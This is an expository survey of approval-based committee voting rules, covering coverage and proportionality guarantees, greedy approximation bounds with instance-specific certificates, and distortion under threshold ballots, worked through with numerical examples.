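So requiring EJR alone can reduce coverage by a quarter from the best possible, while PAV, which satisfies EJR, can reduce it by half. A town that cares about coverage could choose a different committee from PAV's that still satisfies EJR. Brill and Peters also obtained strong coverage guarantees under more demanding requirements, again by carefully filling the seats that the requirement leaves free.

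A JR committee can also protect coverage and total approvals at once. Elkind and colleagues showed that for large k, some JR committee always has coverage within a factor of about 4/3 of the best possible and total approvals within a factor of about √k/2. The second factor is close to the worst-case loss from requiring JR without also protecting coverage. Their construction first meets JR, then reserves up to 2√k seats for the most popular candidates and uses any others for coverage. The coverage guarantee is weaker for smaller k. With 100 seats, the reserve takes 20 and the proof guarantees only 0.55 of the best coverage, compared with 0.73 with 10,000 seats.

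Lackner and Skowron found that 3/4 is also a ceiling on the coverage guarantee of every rule that satisfies lower quota, which means that when voters divide into parties with no candidates in common, each party gets at least its exact share of the seats, rounded down. On the 200-voter profile, such a rule gives the bloc at least 50 seats, so it covers at most 150 voters, while the best committee covers 199. For a committee of k seats, the ceiling is 3/4 + 3/(8k − 4), which approaches 3/4 as k grows.

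The longer article by Lackner and Skowron states this ceiling for a weaker requirement, one that applies only when every party's exact share is a whole number. That requirement is too weak to imply the ceiling. When every share is a whole number, every party is due at least one seat, so a proportional committee covers everybody. A rule could be proportional on those profiles and follow CC on all others, and it would always reach full coverage. The ceiling does hold for PAV and Phragmén's sequential rule because they satisfy lower quota.

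### From AV to CC by changing one number

The p-geometric rules give a voter's approved committee members weights of 1/p, 1/p², 1/p³ and so on, so the choice of p sets how much coverage matters. With p = 1, all members count the same and the rule is AV. With p = 10, a voter's second approved member counts a tenth as much as the first. Once p exceeds n + 1, covering one more voter adds more to the score than all voters' second and later approved members combined, so the rule always elects a committee with the largest possible coverage.

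The coverage guarantee has a short proof. Each covered voter adds at least 1/p to a committee's score, and at most 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ + ... = 1/(p − 1). The rule's committee scores at least as high as CC's, so the number of voters it covers, times 1/(p − 1), is at least the number CC covers, times 1/p. The rule therefore covers at least (p − 1)/p times as many voters as CC.

For p = 2 this guarantee is 1/2, and the true value can't be above 2/3 when k is even. Suppose there are 100 seats, 50 groups of 20 voters who each approve their group's two candidates, and 50 groups of 10 voters who each approve their group's single candidate. Electing a second candidate from a large group adds 20/4 = 5 to the score, the same as electing the candidate from a small group (10/2 = 5). The rule may therefore elect both candidates from every large group, which covers 1,000 of the 1,500 voters, although a committee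 with one candidate from each group would cover all of them.

When p is close to 1, fewer and larger groups can leave more voters unrepresented. With p = 1.1, ten groups that are each 2.36 times the size of a small group can take ten seats each, leaving 90 small groups unrepresented. The table shows how the two guarantees change for 100 seats. The lower end of each range is Lackner and Skowron's bound, and the upper end comes from profiles like these or, for total approvals, from one bloc and many lone voters.

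| p | Guarantee on total approvals | Guarantee on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (AV) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 to 0.11 | 0.33 to 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.04 to 0.075 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| CC | 0.01 | 1 |

Most of the loss in total approvals comes before p reaches 1.5. After that, coverage improves a lot and total approvals fall only a little more.

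### A better compromise that isn't proportional

Lackner and Skowron's hybrid, which fills 76% of the seats by CC and the rest by AV, does better than this trade-off suggests. If each voter covered by the best committee of 100 is credited to one of its members, the 76 members with the most credited voters cover at least 76% of those voters. The 76 members CC chooses cover at least as many. The hybrid therefore guarantees at least 0.76 of the best coverage, as well as the 0.23 of total approvals from its AV seats. The 5-geometric rule guarantees slightly more coverage but at most 0.04 of total approvals.

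The hybrid beats the ceiling for lower-quota rules on coverage from 39 seats onward. On total approvals, it does not beat their ceiling of 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k until ⌊√k⌋ reaches 9, so the result starts at k = 81 seats.

"Beats" here refers to worst cases, and PAV can easily do better on a particular set of ballots. Suppose there are 100 seats, 99 groups of ten voters each approve one candidate of their own, and a group of 11 approves 25 others. PAV elects one candidate from each group and covers all 1,001 voters. The hybrid covers 76 groups with its first 76 seats, then gives the last 24 to the group of 11, whose candidates have the most approvals. It covers only 761 voters, so its guarantee is no better than 0.76.

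Lackner and Skowron expected proportionality to be a compromise between total approvals and coverage. After studying the hybrid, they concluded that it is a separate, third aim. I think a two-party election shows this more clearly than the guarantees do. Suppose 5,100 voters approve one list of 100 candidates and 4,900 approve another. Any committee with a member from each list covers everyone, so CC may fill its 76 seats with 75 candidates from the larger list and one from the smaller. AV then adds 24 more from the larger list. The resulting committee covers every voter and has 99.96% of the maximum total approvals, but 49% of the voters have only one of the 100 seats. A 51–49 split also covers everyone but has 98% of the maximum total, so it does slightly worse on these two measures.

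### The voter who does worst

A stricter egalitarian would maximize the number of approved committee members for the voter who has the fewest, rather than the number of covered voters. Almost every rule has a guarantee of zero on this measure.

In an eight-seat version of Lackner and Skowron's example, 999 voters approve the same eight candidates and one voter approves eight others. AV, PAV, Phragmén's sequential rule and Monroe's rule all give the eight seats to the majority's candidates, so the remaining voter has no approved member. A committee with four members from each list would give every voter four, so the ratio for the worst-off voter is 0/4.

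This is hard to count as a flaw in the rules, because giving the dissenter four representatives would take away half the representatives of each of the other 999 voters.

Lackner and Skowron list sequential CC among the rules that leave the dissenter in their example unrepresented, but it doesn't, because after the first seat the dissenter is the only voter left to cover. It does fail on other ballots. Suppose voters 1 to 18 are filling two seats. Voters 1 to 9 approve one candidate and voters 10 to 18 approve another, so electing these two would cover everyone. Voters 5 to 14 approve a third candidate, and voters 1 to 3 and 15 to 18 approve a fourth. Sequential CC picks the third candidate, who has ten supporters, and then the fourth, who adds seven. Voter 4 is left unrepresented, so the ratio is zero again.

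CC itself has a guarantee of 1/k. If any committee gives every voter an approved member, CC finds such a committee, so its worst-off voter has at least one. No committee can give its worst-off voter more than k approved members.

### Counting mismatches instead

In 2007 Brams, Kilgour and Sanver proposed a rule, minimax approval voting, that also looks after the worst-served voter but measures satisfaction differently. The distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of candidates on which they differ, either approved but not elected or elected but not approved:

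distance = |A_i| + k − 2 × |A_i ∩ W|

The rule elects the committee whose largest distance from any ballot is as small as possible. In the election with one dissenter, the majority's committee is at distance 0 from 999 ballots and 16 from the dissenter's. The four–four committee is at distance 8 from every ballot. The majority's committee, which scored zero earlier, therefore has a largest distance twice that of the best committee.

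On this measure, a simple method always comes within a factor of 3 of the best committee. It picks any voter and elects the committee of size k closest to that voter's ballot. Let D be the largest distance from the best committee to any ballot. The elected committee is at least as close to the chosen ballot as the best committee is, so that distance is at most D. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the elected committee to any other ballot is at most the sum of the distances from the elected committee to the chosen ballot, from the chosen ballot to the best committee, and from the best committee to the other ballot. Each of these is at most D, so the total is at most 3D. The distance can be exactly 3D. Suppose there is one seat, one voter approves a and b, and another approves b and c. Electing b gives a distance of 1 from both ballots, so D is 1. If the method picks the first voter,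 it may elect a, which is at distance 3 from the second voter's ballot.

AV does slightly better. In *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) report a factor of 3 − 2/(k + 1), which is 2 for one seat and 2.78 for eight. If AV's committee differs from the best minimax committee in t seats, choosing it instead raises any voter's distance by at most 2t. Because AV's committee has at least as many total approvals, raising one voter's distance must lower another's. That other voter approves more of the t members found only on AV's committee than of the t found only on the minimax committee, so their ballot is at distance at least t + 1 from the minimax committee. D is therefore at least t + 1. Since AV's largest distance is at most D + 2t, the factor is at most 3 − 2/(t + 1), which is at most 3 − 2/(k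 + 1) because t is at most k.

Under AV with a fixed tie-breaking rule, no voter can get a better committee by misreporting which candidates they approve. Minimax approval voting lacks this protection, and finding its winning committee is NP-hard.

If the rule doesn't need to encourage honest voting, fast methods can get closer to the optimum. In 2010 Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis brought the factor down to 2 by solving an easier version of the problem, in which a candidate can be partly elected, and rounding the answer. In 2014 Byrka and Sornat gave an approximation scheme, which gets within a factor of 1 + ε for any ε above zero but takes longer to run as ε shrinks. In 2007 LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta tested fast heuristics that keep exchanging committee members as long as this helps, and found them very close to the optimum on average.

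### When the ratio is infinite

It is harder to protect a rule against manipulation by groups of voters than by single voters. Suppose there is one seat, Ann approves x and y, Ben approves only y, and Carl approves only x. Under AV, x and y tie, and x wins because ties are broken alphabetically. If Ann leaves x off her ballot, y wins, which makes Ben happier and leaves Ann just as happy as before. Caragiannis and colleagues call a rule strongly group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport its approvals to make one member better off without making another member worse off.

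Such a rule can't even satisfy unanimity when there are at least k + 2 candidates. Unanimity requires only that if all voters approve the same k candidates and nobody else, those candidates win. The proof turns an election with ranked ballots into one with approval ballots. Each voter who ranks m candidates becomes m − 1 voters, who approve the top one, the top two, and so on, and all of them also approve k − 1 extra candidates. A rule with both properties would elect all the extra candidates and one of the ranked ones, so it would give a single-winner rule for rankings that no voter can manipulate. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if there are at least three candidates and every one of them can win, such a rule must always elect one particular voter's first choice. But if that voter approves two candidates equally, they can help either of two friends by dropping one name from the ballot,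 which the rule was supposed to prevent.

If a rule violates unanimity, there is some profile where every voter wants the same committee and the rule elects another one. The largest distance between a ballot and the elected committee is then at least 2, while the best possible is 0. The rule's approximation ratio for minimax approval voting is therefore infinite, even if it got only one seat wrong.

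### Where the zero is

The infinite ratio and the earlier guarantee of zero both arise because a ratio depends on what counts as zero. In the election with one dissenter, every ballot has eight names, so a voter's distance from the committee is 16 minus twice the number of members they approve. Ranking committees by the fewest members any voter approves therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the largest distance, but the ratios are completely different.

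The majority's committee looks good under a third measure, the number of candidates on whom a voter and the committee agree, including those the voter doesn't approve and the committee doesn't contain. If the ballot also lists 84 candidates whom nobody approves, for 100 in all, every voter agrees with the committee on at least those 84.

| Count for the worst-served voter | Majority's committee | Best committee | Majority's committee compared with the best |
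|---|---|---|---|
| Approved members | 0 | 4 | a ratio of 0 |
| Distance | 16 | 8 | worse by a factor of 2 |
| Candidates agreed on | 84 | 92 | a ratio of 0.91 |

The best committee and the dissenter's complaint are the same in every row. Only the third row depends on the 84 hopeless candidates. Without them, the dissenter would disagree with the majority's committee on all 16 candidates, and the ratio would return to 0.

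Minimax approval voting can favor a voter with a long ballot, because such a ballot is far from every committee. Suppose again that 999 voters approve the same eight candidates, but that the dissenter approves 24 others. Electing all eight winners from the dissenter's list leaves every voter at distance 16, while any other committee leaves the dissenter at 18 or more. The rule therefore gives the dissenter all eight seats. That committee has 8 approvals out of a possible 7,992 and covers one voter out of 1,000. Both ratios approach zero as the number of voters grows, so the rule's guarantee is zero for both total approvals and coverage, even though it always minimizes the largest distance.

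## What greedy selection guarantees and how a single run can prove more

A town benefits from CC's perfect coverage guarantee only if it can find CC's committee. There are about 30 million possible committees with 30 candidates and ten seats, and more than 10^20 with 100 candidates and 20 seats.

CC and PAV are both NP-hard, but they can sometimes be computed in practice. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* describes the usual approach of using an integer programming solver, software that searches for the best set of yes-or-no decisions under given constraints. For PAV, there is one decision per candidate (elected or not) and k decisions per voter (at least one approved member, at least two, and so on). The number of yes decisions for each voter must equal the number of winners that voter approves, and these decisions score 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the solver finishes, it returns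 an exact PAV committee, but there is no guarantee that it will finish quickly on a large election.

The sequential versions always finish quickly. Computer scientists call such methods greedy because they always take the largest immediate gain.

### Shrinking gains

Adding a candidate to a committee raises its coverage by the number of that candidate's supporters who don't yet approve any member. This number can only fall as the committee grows. In the 30/20/5 election, c4 adds 20 voters to an empty committee, and still 20 if c1 is already on it, but none if c5 is. Measures with such diminishing returns are called submodular. If f(S) is the coverage of a committee S, and T contains all of S and possibly more, then for any candidate c outside T

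f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {c}) − f(T)

The PAV score is also submodular, because each additional committee member a voter approves adds less to that voter's score than the one before. The total number of approvals is submodular too, but only as a borderline case, because a candidate adds the same amount whoever else is on the committee.

In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher used this property to bound how far greedy selection can fall short. Chakrabarty and Cote (2023) give a short version of the argument in *A Primal-Dual Analysis of Monotone Submodular Maximization*. Let OPT be the coverage of the best committee of size k, and let S be the greedy committee at some stage. Adding the members of the best committee to S one at a time produces a committee that covers at least OPT voters, so the additions gain at least OPT − f(S) in total. Each member would gain at least as much if added directly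 to S, because gains only shrink as the committee grows. The k direct gains therefore add up to at least OPT − f(S), and the largest is at least (OPT − f(S))/k.

The greedy method takes the largest gain on offer, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. With three seats, the gap is at most 2/3 of the optimum after one step, 4/9 after two and 8/27 after three. In general,

sequential CC's coverage / best coverage ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

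This is 0.70 for three seats and 0.64 for 20, and it falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as committees grow.

### An election that attains the bound

Suppose 81 voters in three districts of 27 are filling three seats. Each district has a local candidate whom all its voters approve. There are also three general candidates. In each district, nine voters approve the first, six others approve the second, and another four approve the third.

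The three local candidates together cover all 81 voters. In the first round of Sequential CC, the first general candidate and each local candidate tie with 27 supporters. If the rule elects the general candidate, the second general candidate and each local candidate tie with 18 uncovered supporters. If it then elects the second general candidate, the third general candidate and each local candidate tie with 12. The final committee may therefore consist of the three general candidates, who cover 27 + 18 + 12 = 57 of the 81 voters, a ratio of 0.70.

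The example also works without ties. In a much larger copy of this election, one extra supporter for each general candidate would make the rule choose the wrong candidate at every step and hardly change the ratio. Lackner and Skowron listed sequential CC's coverage guarantee as between 1 − 1/e and 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. The greedy proof establishes the upper figure, so that is the exact guarantee.

### What no fast method can beat

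In 1998 Feige proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best coverage above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard when the number of seats can grow. With only three seats, a computer can try every set of three candidates. *Tight Approximation for Proportional Approval Voting* (Dudycz, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2020) reports a result by Manurangsi that, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, any method that guarantees more than 1 − 1/e takes roughly as long as checking all the committees.

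They also worked out the corresponding figure for PAV. Their proof uses two kinds of elections that Feige constructed, which are NP-hard to tell apart. In the first, some committee gives every voter a representative. In the second, no committee scores noticeably better than if its members' supporters were scattered at random, with an average of one approved member per voter. The table shows how many approved members voters have in the random case and the PAV score this gives.

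| Approved members | Share of voters | Points for coverage | Points for PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 | 1 | about 2.1 |
| Average per voter | | 0.632 | 0.797 |

A committee that represents everyone scores at least 1 per voter. A fast method that always achieved at least 0.80 of the best PAV score could therefore be used to distinguish the two kinds of election, which would mean P = NP.

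Dudycz and colleagues also found a fast method that reaches this limit, which they give as 0.7965. It first solves an easier problem in which a candidate can hold a fraction of a seat, then rounds the fractions to whole seats. A voter loses most when the fractions held by the candidates they approve add up to one seat and are spread thinly over many candidates. After rounding, the number of winners such a voter approves follows the distribution in the table.

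Sequential PAV has the general guarantee of 0.63. Dudycz and colleagues showed that its true guarantee is at most 0.787, so in the worst case it does at least slightly worse than their method. They left the exact value open.

These factors mean something different when applied to a committee's shortfall, the gap between its score and the highest conceivable score. Under PAV, the highest conceivable score is the one reached if every voter approves every member. If the best committee reaches 95% of that score, a committee with twice the shortfall reaches 90%, but a committee with half the best score reaches only 47.5%. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* reports a fast method by Byrka, Skowron and Sornat whose shortfall under PAV is never more than 2.36 times that of the best committee. For CC, no fast method can guarantee any such factor unless P = NP.

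### Proving more about one election

A run can do as badly as the bound only if the members of the best committee have no supporters in common, each member offers the same gain at every step, and every greedy choice takes an equal share of each member's supporters. The districts were designed to meet all three conditions.

A greedy choice usually either belongs to the best committee or takes most of its voters from one or two of that committee's members. Suppose the first of three winners belongs to a best committee. The other two members can then close the remaining gap, so each later step closes at least half of it instead of a third. The gap is at most 2/3 after the first step, 1/3 after the second and 1/6 after the third, which raises the guarantee from 0.70 to 0.83.

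Nobody knows in advance whether the first winner belongs to a best committee. But the greedy proof contains an inequality that anyone can check on the actual ballots:

OPT ≤ f(S) + the k largest gains that candidates outside S still offer

Here S can be any committee, even an unfinished one. In the 30/20/5 election, sequential CC elects c1, c4 and c7 and covers 55 voters. No other candidate would add anyone, so the optimum is at most 55 + 0 and the committee is optimal. The general bound guarantees only 0.70 of the optimum. In the district example, the same sum is 57 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 81, which is the true optimum, so the actual ratio is 57/81, or about 0.70.

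This check needs no extra work, because sequential CC computes all these gains anyway. Its guarantee is never worse than the general bound, provided we keep the smallest upper limit from the run. If U is that limit, every greedy step closes at least 1/k of the distance to U, so the earlier proof works with U in place of OPT. The committee's score is therefore at least a 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k fraction of U.

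For total approvals, the check is exact from the start, because the k largest gains over an empty committee add up to AV's total, which is the optimum.

### Counting the same voters twice

For coverage, the check can overestimate the optimum. If four voters who all approve c10, c11 and c12 are added to the 30/20/5 election, Sequential CC still covers 55 voters, which remains optimal. Each of the three new candidates would add four voters, so the sum is 55 + 12 = 67. This exceeds the total of 59 voters because the sum counts the same four people three times.

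Balkanski, Qian and Singer (2021) avoid this in *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* by giving each voter a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of supporters of the most popular candidate on that voter's ballot. The weights of any one candidate's supporters then add up to at most 1, so a committee of k members can only cover voters whose weights add up to k or less.

In the enlarged election, each voter in the four blocs accounts for 1/30, 1/20, 1/5 and 1/4 of a seat, respectively. The 55 smallest shares add up to three seats, so no three-seat committee can cover more than 55 voters. The greedy committee covers 55, so it is optimal. The full method, called DUAL, refines the shares, repeats the calculation from partly filled committees, and keeps the lowest limit on coverage.

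Chakrabarty and Cote instead combine several limits into a better one. Their example amounts to an election with seven voters and three seats:

- voters 1, 2 and 3 approve A
- voters 3, 4 and 5 approve B
- voters 5 and 6 approve C
- voters 6 and 7 approve D

Sequential CC may elect A, C and D and miss voter 4, while A, B and D cover everyone. The limit on how many voters three candidates can cover is easier to calculate if we replace the three largest gains with three times the largest one. Starting from the empty committee, the limit is 3 × 3 = 9. Starting from A and B, who cover five voters, it is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11.

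We can also average the two starting points, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, before looking for the largest gain. The average coverage is 5/3. The average gains are 2 for A, B and D and 5/3 for C, so the limit is 5/3 + 3 × 2 = 7 2/3, below both 9 and 11. Averaging helps because A and B offer the largest gains from one starting point and none from the other. The answer is obvious with only seven voters, but the same calculation works on elections where it isn't.

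Their algorithm chooses the weights as it fills the seats, and it elects A, B and D here. They proved that its committee's score is always at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k times the limit it computes. In their tests, greedy selection usually did as well or slightly better, so the algorithm is useful mainly for computing the limit.

### Curvature and sharpness

Other researchers have looked for a feature of the problem that rules out bad cases. The oldest is curvature, which Conforti and Cornuéjols introduced in 1984. Torrico, Singh and Pokutta (2020), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Greedy Algorithm*, define it as

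γ = 1 − min over candidates c of (c's gain when everyone else is already elected) / (c's gain alone)

Greedy selection then always reaches at least (1 − e^(−γ))/γ of the optimum. This fraction is close to 1 when γ is close to 0, about 0.79 when γ = 0.5 and about 0.63 when γ = 1.

For coverage, the fraction is the share of a candidate's supporters who approve nobody else. If even one candidate's supporters all approve someone else, γ equals 1. This is true of every candidate in the 30/20/5 election, so the curvature bound is 0.63 even though the committee is optimal.

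Curvature is more useful for PAV when ballots are short. If no voter approves more than b candidates, a candidate added after all the others are elected still contributes at least 1/b of a point per supporter, so γ is at most 1 − 1/b. Sequential PAV therefore gets at least 0.79 times the best PAV score if voters approve at most two candidates, and 0.73 times if they approve at most three.

The same idea applies when seats are restricted, such as to at most two members from each department. Greedy selection then guarantees only 1/2 of the optimal score, and *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives the bound for curvature γ as 1/(1 + γ).

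*A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity* (2017) describes the gap between greedy selection's guarantee and its results as a major mystery. It argues that curvature doesn't explain the gap, because practical problems are often far from additive and greedy selection still does very well on them.

Torrico and colleagues proposed sharpness instead. Roughly, a problem is sharp if solutions that differ a lot from the best one are clearly worse. In their most useful version, the largest gain must not shrink as fast as the gap does:

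largest gain ≥ (OPT − f(S))^(1 − θ) × OPT^θ / k

With θ = 0 this is the ordinary greedy inequality. A larger θ, up to 1, gives a guarantee of 1 − (1 − θ)^(1/θ), which is 0.75 for θ = 0.5. (The full definition has a second parameter, set to 1 here.) In the 30/20/5 election, θ can be at most 0.46, because after c1 and c4 the gap and the largest gain are both 5. The guarantee is then 0.74, barely above the general one.

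A third condition, stability, requires the best committee to remain the only best one after any distortion of the measure by up to a factor of two. Greedy selection then finds that committee, but Torrico and colleagues point out that picking the k candidates who do best individually finds it too. In an election, AV and CC would therefore choose the same committee, which is a lot to assume.

### How close greedy selection came

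Balkanski and colleagues tested their certificates on eight problems. One was to choose YouTube users connected to as many other users as possible, which is the coverage problem with the same people as voters and candidates. Another was to station drivers where they would cover the most Uber pickups. The others included recommending movies from a list of 3,706 and placing temperature sensors in a laboratory.

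Their method almost always proved that greedy selection reached more than 0.85 of the optimum, and often more than 0.95. For the YouTube and Uber problems, they also found the true optimum with an integer program. Greedy selection reached more than 0.99 of it for YouTube and between 0.95 and 0.98 for Uber, so the proven ratios fell short of 1 partly because the method's bounds were loose.

Greedy selection is exact for a single choice. Beyond that, the certified ratio was usually lowest for small numbers of choices and rose as the number increased.

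A certificate bounds the optimum from above, so it can be used to evaluate a committee chosen by any method. Balkanski and colleagues also used certificates to evaluate random greedy, which has the same 1 − 1/e guarantee as ordinary greedy selection for problems of this kind. Random greedy did noticeably worse on the same data, so methods with the same worst-case guarantee can perform quite differently in practice.

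Curvature and sharpness were poor tests of a single case, partly because computing them exactly requires trying a huge number of sets. On problems with 20 items and ten choices, computing the curvature took 75 seconds on average and computing the sharpness took 187 seconds. Finding the best set by brute force took about 3.4 seconds, and DUAL took 0.025 seconds.

None of the eight problems was an election, so the ratios show what certificates can prove, not what to expect from ballots.

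### A high PAV score is not proportionality

A committee can have almost the best PAV score and still violate even JR, which PAV always satisfies. Suppose 1,000 voters are filling ten seats. Nine hundred of them approve the same ten candidates, and the other 100 approve only another candidate, d. PAV elects nine of the popular candidates and d, for a score of about 2,646. A committee of all ten popular candidates scores about 2,636, or 99.6% as much, but it violates JR because the 100 voters who approve d are exactly n/k voters with a common candidate and no representative.

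PAV's proportionality comes from a different property of its committee, which is that no single swap would raise the score. The proof that PAV satisfies EJR shows that if a committee violates EJR, some swap raises its score by at least n/(k(k + 1)). In this election that minimum is 9.1 points, and swapping a popular candidate for d gains 10.

This leads to a fast, proportional method that starts with any committee and makes swaps that gain at least that much until none remain. No committee can score more than n × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k), so with ten seats the method stops after at most 322 swaps, however many voters there are. The final committee satisfies EJR but may not have the best PAV score.

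Sequential PAV can violate JR, even when there are only one or two more candidates than seats (Papasotiropoulos 2026, *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule*). Sequential CC, which gives no weight to a voter's second representative, satisfies JR. Elkind and colleagues showed this for a family of methods that includes it.

Thiele preferred to work backward, starting with all the candidates and repeatedly dropping the one whose removal lowers the PAV score least. LiquidFeedback, an online platform for group decisions, uses this method to order proposals. Papasotiropoulos proved that the method does not guarantee any positive fraction of the best PAV score.

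For example, suppose there is one seat and ten groups of 11 voters. All 110 voters approve candidate *a*, and each group also approves ten candidates of its own. Each of those 100 group candidates has ten more supporters who approve nobody else. Dropping *a* lowers the score by only 110/11 = 10 points, because each of *a*'s supporters approves 11 candidates. Dropping a group candidate lowers it by 11/11 + 10 = 11 points. The method therefore drops *a* first, and the winner has 21 approvals instead of 110, a ratio of 0.19. Larger versions of this election make the ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

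The backward method does much better when it has few candidates to drop. If there are 12 candidates for ten seats, the first removal leaves the best possible set of 11, which scores at least as much as any committee of ten. The second removal lowers the score by at most 1/11, so the final committee has at least 10/11, or about 0.91, of the best possible score. With m candidates and k seats, the same argument guarantees at least k/(m − 1) of the best score. Papasotiropoulos also proved that the method satisfies EJR whenever it drops at most two candidates, but may violate it when it drops three or more.

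Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2026), in *Approval-Based Apportionment*, proved that when a candidate can take several seats, as a party can, one notion of being nearly optimal for the PAV score is equivalent to Lindahl priceability, a strong proportionality condition. The equivalence fails for ordinary committees, where each candidate can take only one seat.

Peters and colleagues describe exact PAV as the only known natural rule that satisfies EJR+ and is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other committee is at least as good for every voter and better for some. By contrast, Lackner and Skowron found that sequential PAV and sequential CC can both elect committees that are not Pareto optimal.

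## What yes-or-no ballots hide about strength of preference

The guarantees so far treat every approval as worth the same. But suppose 60 voters approve x and 40 approve y. If x's supporters barely care who wins and y's supporters care a lot, y would be the better winner, but you couldn't tell that from the ballots.

Distortion measures this kind of loss. Each voter i has a utility u_i(c) for every candidate c, which is how much the voter would gain if c were elected. The welfare of a committee is the sum of all voters' utilities for its members, and the distortion of a rule is

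distortion = sup over ballots A of [ sup over utilities u consistent with A of (welfare of the best committee) / (welfare of the committee the rule elects on A) ]

The guarantee covers the worst case over both ballots and utilities. An adversary chooses the ballots, the rule elects a committee, and the adversary then chooses the utilities, consistent with those ballots, that make the committee look as bad as possible.

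Most of this research also assumes that each voter's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains that without some such limit, every rule has distortion at least of order m, the number of candidates. Suppose 100 voters each have a different favorite among 100 candidates, and one voter cares a million times as much as any other. If that voter's identity is unknown, a lottery can do no better than give each candidate a 1% chance, which yields about 1% of the best welfare. A rule that always picks the same winner can do far worse. Giving every voter the same total rules out such cases, but it also means that a voter with a great deal at stake counts no more than one with almost nothing at stake.

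### Two sets of utilities behind the same ballots

We also need to know how voters turn utilities into approvals. In the simplest model, they all approve every candidate whose utility is at least some common threshold. Suppose there are 100 candidates, one seat and a threshold of 0.005. The average utility is 0.01, so voters approve everyone worth at least half as much to them as the average candidate. All of them approve a and b and nobody else. Their utilities could be either of these:

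| | a | b | Each other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0 |

Because the ballots are the same in both cases, a deterministic rule elects the same winner in both, and in one of them that winner gives only 1/199 of the best possible welfare.

A higher threshold narrows the gap between a and b, but it can make the distortion infinite. With 100 candidates and a threshold of 0.02, voters who like all the candidates about equally approve nobody. The rule must still elect someone, and every voter may have utility 0 for that winner and 1/99 for each of the others. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, proved that with one seat and 100 candidates, no deterministic rule using a single threshold can guarantee a distortion below 98, whatever the threshold.

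### Counting each approval at its lowest possible value

Latifian and colleagues also studied ballots with more than one threshold. With t thresholds, each voter sorts the candidates into t + 1 grades, and an ordinary approval ballot has t = 1. Their rule replaces each utility with the lowest value its grade allows and elects the committee with the highest total.

With 100 candidates and two thresholds, the thresholds would be about 0.071 and 0.005. A candidate in a voter's top grade then counts 0.071, one in the middle grade counts 0.005, and one in the bottom grade counts nothing. With one threshold, every approval counts the same, so the rule is approval voting (AV). If we instead measure welfare by each voter's favorite committee member, the one-threshold rule is Chamberlin–Courant (CC).

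The proof that this rule works has four steps. Suppose there are n voters and k seats, and neighboring thresholds differ by a factor of δ, which is about 14 in the example.

1. The best committee is at least as good as an average one, so its welfare is at least nk/m.
2. The lowest threshold is 1/(2m). Members of the best committee whom voters put in the bottom grade therefore contribute less than nk/(2m) in total, which is at most half of the best welfare.
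3. At least half of the best welfare comes from higher grades. Counting those utilities at their lowest value shrinks them by at most a factor of δ, so the best committee's count is at least 1/(2δ) of its true welfare.
4. The elected committee has at least as high a count, and its true welfare is at least its count.

The distortion is therefore at most 2δ. Since t steps of size δ must lead from 1 down to 1/(2m), this equals 2(2m)^(1/t).

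A lottery lowers the bound. Half of the time, it elects the committee with the highest count, and the other half it elects k candidates at random. For 100 candidates and one threshold, Latifian and colleagues raise the threshold to 0.1. AV's committee then has welfare of at least a tenth of (best welfare − 0.1nk), and a random committee has at least 0.01nk on average. The two terms with nk cancel when we add these up, which leaves a tenth of the best welfare. Each half happens with probability 1/2, so the lottery gets at least a twentieth. The general bound is

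distortion of the lottery ≤ 2 × min(m^(1/(t+1)), m/k)

where m/k comes from the fact that a random committee includes each member of the best one with probability k/m.

The table gives the bounds for one seat and 100 candidates. The lower bounds apply to every rule of that type and to any choice of thresholds.

| Thresholds | Deterministic: at most | Deterministic: at least | Lottery: at most | Lottery: at least |
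|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 98 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 28 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 |

The improvement from 400 to 20 holds only on average over many draws, and half of the draws don't use the ballots at all, so few towns would fill an office that way. Adding a second threshold reduces 400 to 28 without any randomness.

The lower bounds for deterministic rules extend the example with a and b. If the lowest threshold is at most 1/99, two thresholds must leave a gap of at least a factor of √99, about 10, between 1 and 1/99. Voters put two candidates in the grade with that gap, the rule elects one, and the example gives the other the higher utility. With k seats, the example needs k + 1 such candidates, so the rule must leave one out. For committees of any fixed size, the lower and upper bounds grow at the same rate, m^(1/t) for deterministic rules and m^(1/(t+1)) for lotteries.

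Much remains unknown about larger committees. With ten seats, 100 candidates and one threshold, the best distortion a deterministic rule can achieve for total utility is known only to lie between 8 and 400. When welfare counts only each voter's favorite member, Latifian and colleagues give upper and lower bounds that grow at the same rate. This holds for lotteries at every committee size, and for deterministic rules as long as the committee leaves out a fixed share of the candidates.

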